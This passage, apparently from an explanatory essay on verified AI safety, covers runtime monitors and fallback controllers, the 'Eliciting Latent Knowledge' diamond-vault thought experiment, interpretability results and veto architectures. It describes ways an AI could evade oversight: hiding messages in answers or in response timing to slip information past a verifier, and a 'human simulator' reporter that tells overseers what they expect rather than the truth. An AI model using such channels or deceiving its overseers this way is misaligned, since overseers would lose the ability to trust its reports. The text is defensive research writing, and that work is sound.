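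How well this reply works depends on how much of the environment the designers control. They can put film on a door or shield a chip, but they can't remove loose wheels and costumed children from public roads. Ammann accepts such limits and recommends the approach for well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains, not for chatbots. One sceptic, who had been offered co-authorship of the original paper, complains in the comments that advocates cite closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but talk about AI in general when arguing that it is important. The criticism is fair for the programme's broader claims, but not for its use on a power grid.

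### Verification as one layer

Ammann, like Dalrymple and colleagues, would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with incoming readings and switches to a simpler backup controller if the two diverge. The monitor is a version of the innovation test, so its warning may come too late, as on the icy road. In one design, the advanced controller stays in charge only while the backup could still bring the system to safety, so the verifier only has to look a few steps ahead. For driving, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a full set of rules within specified scenarios and a smaller core of safety rules outside them.

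Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. The sceptic, who calls monitoring an excellent idea, therefore goes too far in saying it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The objection does show that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their methods as part of a portfolio and recommend defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection. A proof can remove a large class of errors, in which the software departs from its specification, and leave the other layers to deal with errors in the model and the specification.

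Information can also bypass the verifier. To stop an AI system from hiding messages in its answers, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter points out that the time the system takes to answer could also carry information. If an observer can distinguish a thousand delays, each answer can carry up to about ten more bits.

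Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm is necessarily incomplete, and proposes enforcing safety limits physically, regardless of the software's state. For example, a car mechanically limited to 10 mph has about a twentieth of the kinetic energy it would have at 45 mph, whether or not its software recognises the person in front of it. The limit requires no category for people, but it also prevents most ordinary uses of a car.

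### The guarded diamond

A learned world model does not by itself solve the problem of missing channels. Training can pick up signals that nobody listed, but the verifier can't use a fact that the model registers until somebody connects it to the human terms used in the specification. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains this difficulty with a thought experiment.

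An AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes video from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of it. The predicted video would still look good, so people would approve the plan.

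To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the screen in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in cases they can't judge.

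At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond's location and reports it. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible theft | Yes | No | No |
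| Theft behind a convincing screen | No | No | Yes |

The two get the same score on every training example, as the models using obstacles and brake lights did. If people mislabel a few examples, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

The problem is worth solving because the predictor has information that the people lack. If the screen is perfect, the final video is the same with or without the diamond, so by the data processing inequality nobody can tell from that video alone whether the diamond is there. The predictor also receives the planned actions, which can reveal the theft. But if the thief used a route that affected neither the actions nor the earlier video, the predictor's state would contain no trace of the theft. A perfect reporter could recover information that the final video leaves out, but only if the predictor had received it.

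### Attempts to train an honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues propose a series of remedies and look for a case where each one fails. In one, people stage thefts that fool other people, then label those examples truthfully. This rules out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that copies a very careful observer. Even a very careful observer fails when a theft relies on something no human understands. AI assistants could help people understand more, but training might improve the predictor faster.

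Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's features to human concepts. However, the dictionary may grow with the predictor. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, a short rule can find the diamond by checking every point. If its features don't correspond to objects at all, the dictionary could be longer than a model of the person asking.

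"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that wait for the predicted video, since the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the theft will occur. In its counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At the moment of tampering, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers "yes, the diamond is safe" at that point is faster than the translator.

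These failures may not happen. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training, and they look for methods that work even in the worst case. An engineer who needs a reporter for one car could accept a method that usually works, and test it by staging hazards that the cameras can't show. Such tests would be weaker evidence about an AI system that searches for plans its overseers can't understand.

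A learned world model may also fail to keep a fact that matters for safety. Wang and colleagues distinguish information sufficient for a task from information sufficient for safety. Some models predict only rewards and the value of actions, and need not represent anything else. If a delivery robot's training rewards only fast journeys, its model might represent a person at the kerb and a post in the same way, because the difference rarely affects the journey time. If so, no reporter could recover the difference from the model.

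### What interpretability research can translate

Attempts to read a model's internal state directly, mostly with language models, have had mixed results. Researchers can often train a simple probe to detect a concept they already have labels for. Finding concepts that nobody has labelled is harder, though sparse autoencoders did find some candidates in the galaxy study.

In March 2025, however, a team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, particularly on kinds of request missing from the training data, so the team gave this line of research lower priority. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit group, trained autoencoders on the same language model and data but with different random starting weights, and found that only about 30 per cent of the features matched. If a safety engineer used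 the features from one run as the model's ontology, another run would produce a substantially different ontology.

The probes' success suggests that the models contained information about harmful intent and that the autoencoders represented it poorly. Neither result shows that the models lack the concepts. These results still matter for a safety argument because an autoencoder's features never reproduce the original activity exactly, and a hazard could be in the part they leave out.

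Other work in 2025 traced how features combine to produce an answer. Anthropic's researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one success, they found that a language model added two numbers along two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the addition, it described the school method of carrying the one. The model may have had no access to its own method, but its answer resembles the human simulator's because it was what a person would expect to hear.

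Partial translation can still be useful. In another Anthropic exercise, four teams looked for an objective that colleagues had trained into a language model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, with techniques that included sparse autoencoders, and the team without that access did not. This shows that such tools can help people find a problem, but a proof would require assurance that they had found every one.

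### Coverage and the ability to check

Making a world model broader usually makes it harder to check. A computer that checks a million states a second can cover every state of a hand-written model with 20 yes-or-no variables in about one second. With 60 variables, the same check would take more than 36,000 years. Verifiers avoid checking every state by using the model's structure, for instance by proving something about all stationary objects at once. Learned features rarely have such structure. Ammann agrees with critics that reasoning about the weights of large models is intractable, and would instead verify a separate, readable world model containing at most small neural networks.

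Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that language models write the world model as a program people can read. Ammann adds that AI assistants could look for surprising consequences of a draft and show them to the experts. This could help with categories like crossing mid-block, which any driver would accept once somebody mentioned it. It helps less with signals like that of race in X-rays, which networks can detect but radiologists still can't describe.

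Another option is to run both kinds of model and give them different powers. Let H be the set of actions that the checked, hand-written model permits, and L the set to which the learned model raises no objection. The system may act only within

H ∩ L,

the actions in both sets. The learned model can then veto an action but can't authorise one that the checked model forbids, so the original proof still holds however badly the learned model fails. If the learned model reacts to a loose wheel that the written model has no word for, the car can slow down before anyone has translated the reaction. Engineers can look at the recording afterwards and decide whether the written model needs a new category.

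If the learned model can veto actions, its false alarms will sometimes stop the car unnecessarily, and at some moments there may be no action that both it and the checked model permit. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe, so the system needs a fallback that the checked model permits and the learned model can't veto. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and representations can make a system and its evaluator fail together, so the learned model should also be trained on different data from the system it supervises.
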